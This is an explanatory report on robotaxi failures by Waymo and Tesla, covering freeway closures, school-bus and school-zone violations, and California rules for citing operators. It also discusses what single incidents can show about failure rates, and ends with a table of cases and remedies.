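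In the traffic break on Interstate 280, the car obstructed the emergency services by moving, and the officers had to stop it instead of attending to the traffic and the debris. The highway patrol also said it had had no communication with Waymo about the incident. In the example trip, the ambulance crew would have the same difficulty if the taxi blocked the street and nobody inside could move it. A direct line to the operator would help only if somebody there could move the car within seconds.

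### Citing a company for its car's driving

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver, so they have nobody to ticket when a driverless car breaks a rule. In California, rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let police cite the company instead. The rules also let the DMV place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet for public safety, according to Freedom Bunker. The November order is an example of a targeted restriction because it covers service on freeways but not on city streets.

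A citation applies to one completed trip, whereas a restriction bars a company's cars from a situation until the company shows that they can handle it. Citing a human driver gives only that driver a reason to change. Citing an operator can lead to a correction in thousands of cars, but only if the operator investigates the cause. A company that provides half a million rides a week could instead treat small penalties as a running cost.

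#### Tesla in school zones

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file to consider whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones, after receiving a petition on 23 September, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The petition concerns the Model Y and the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, when the automated system is driving. Nobody has reported a crash or an injury.

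The evidence is thin, consisting of three social media videos and four reported incidents. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* lists the incidents as one complaint to NHTSA and three social media reports. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition. It will open a formal investigation, which could lead to a recall, only if it accepts the petition.

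Investigators should be able to establish easily whether the cars were speeding, because each car measures its own speed. They would also need each car's position and the hours when the lower limit applied. Estimating how common the problem is would be much harder, because Tesla does not publish the size of its active fleet. NHTSA puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000, but this may be the number that Tesla certified in Texas rather than the number in daily use. Independent counts up to June found only a few dozen. Four incidents among 30 cars would suggest a much more widespread fault than four among 1,000.

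### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. A case after a repair can also show that the repair did not end the problem, as the November closures did for the June recall. A month without incidents does not prove that a repair worked, since the cars may simply have met few closures.

A case involving a robotaxi is more informative than one involving a human driver, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake, as seven did in the Bay Area on 18 May. Those seven cars may have shared a single fault, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the number of faults.

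A case is even more useful when its cause is known. If Waymo had known only that its cars were passing school buses, its engineers might have tried to improve stop-arm detection, which would not have helped a car that had already detected the arm.

Cases cannot show how common a failure is, because the number recorded depends on who is monitoring. Buses with cameras produce a list of violations, but nobody keeps a similar list of blocked lanes. The absence of documented violations in Los Angeles could mean that the cars behaved well there or that nobody recorded the violations. Waymo's argument that the incidents are isolated has to be judged against the number of trips that encountered similar conditions. Three cars entering a closed zone are a tiny share of half a million weekly trips, but most of those trips never come near a freeway closure. If 200 trips passed one that week and three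 cars drove in, the failure rate was 1.5 per cent.

A case also doesn't show whether human drivers do better. In Austin, for example, five other vehicles also passed the bus. A list of robotaxi violations is no argument for returning to human drivers without a comparison of violation rates.

The table lists the main cases, with the condition that each one breached and the result of the remedy.

| Case | Condition | Who detected it | Remedy | Did it hold? |
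|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ramp, April 2024 | Third parties | Other road users | Roadside team; other cars took different routes | Lanes clear within 30 minutes |
| School buses in Atlanta and Austin, autumn 2025 | Law | Television video, school districts, Waymo's monitoring | Software repair in November, recall in December | No: most reported incidents came later, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
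| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Law | Bus cameras | None announced by March 2026 | NTSB investigation open in March 2026 |
| Child in Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | Safety | The car itself; school camera | None announced in Waymo's account | No federal finding by March 2026 |
| Phoenix freeway closures, April 2026 | Law, third parties | Waymo's internal review | Temporary restriction and operational measures | No: seven cars entered closed lanes in May |
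| Bay Area freeway closures, May 2026 | Law, third parties | Passenger, police, Waymo's internal review | Freeway pause, recall and new software | No: three cars entered a closure in November |
| Route 101 closure, November 2026 | Law, third parties | Cited by the DMV | California freeway ban; Waymo's suspension elsewhere | In force since 11 November |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280, November 2026 | Law, third parties | Highway patrol, public video | The same ban and suspension | In force since 11 November |
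| Tesla school zones, October 2026 | Law (alleged) | Public complaints and videos | None yet | NHTSA's decision due by about 21 January 2027 |
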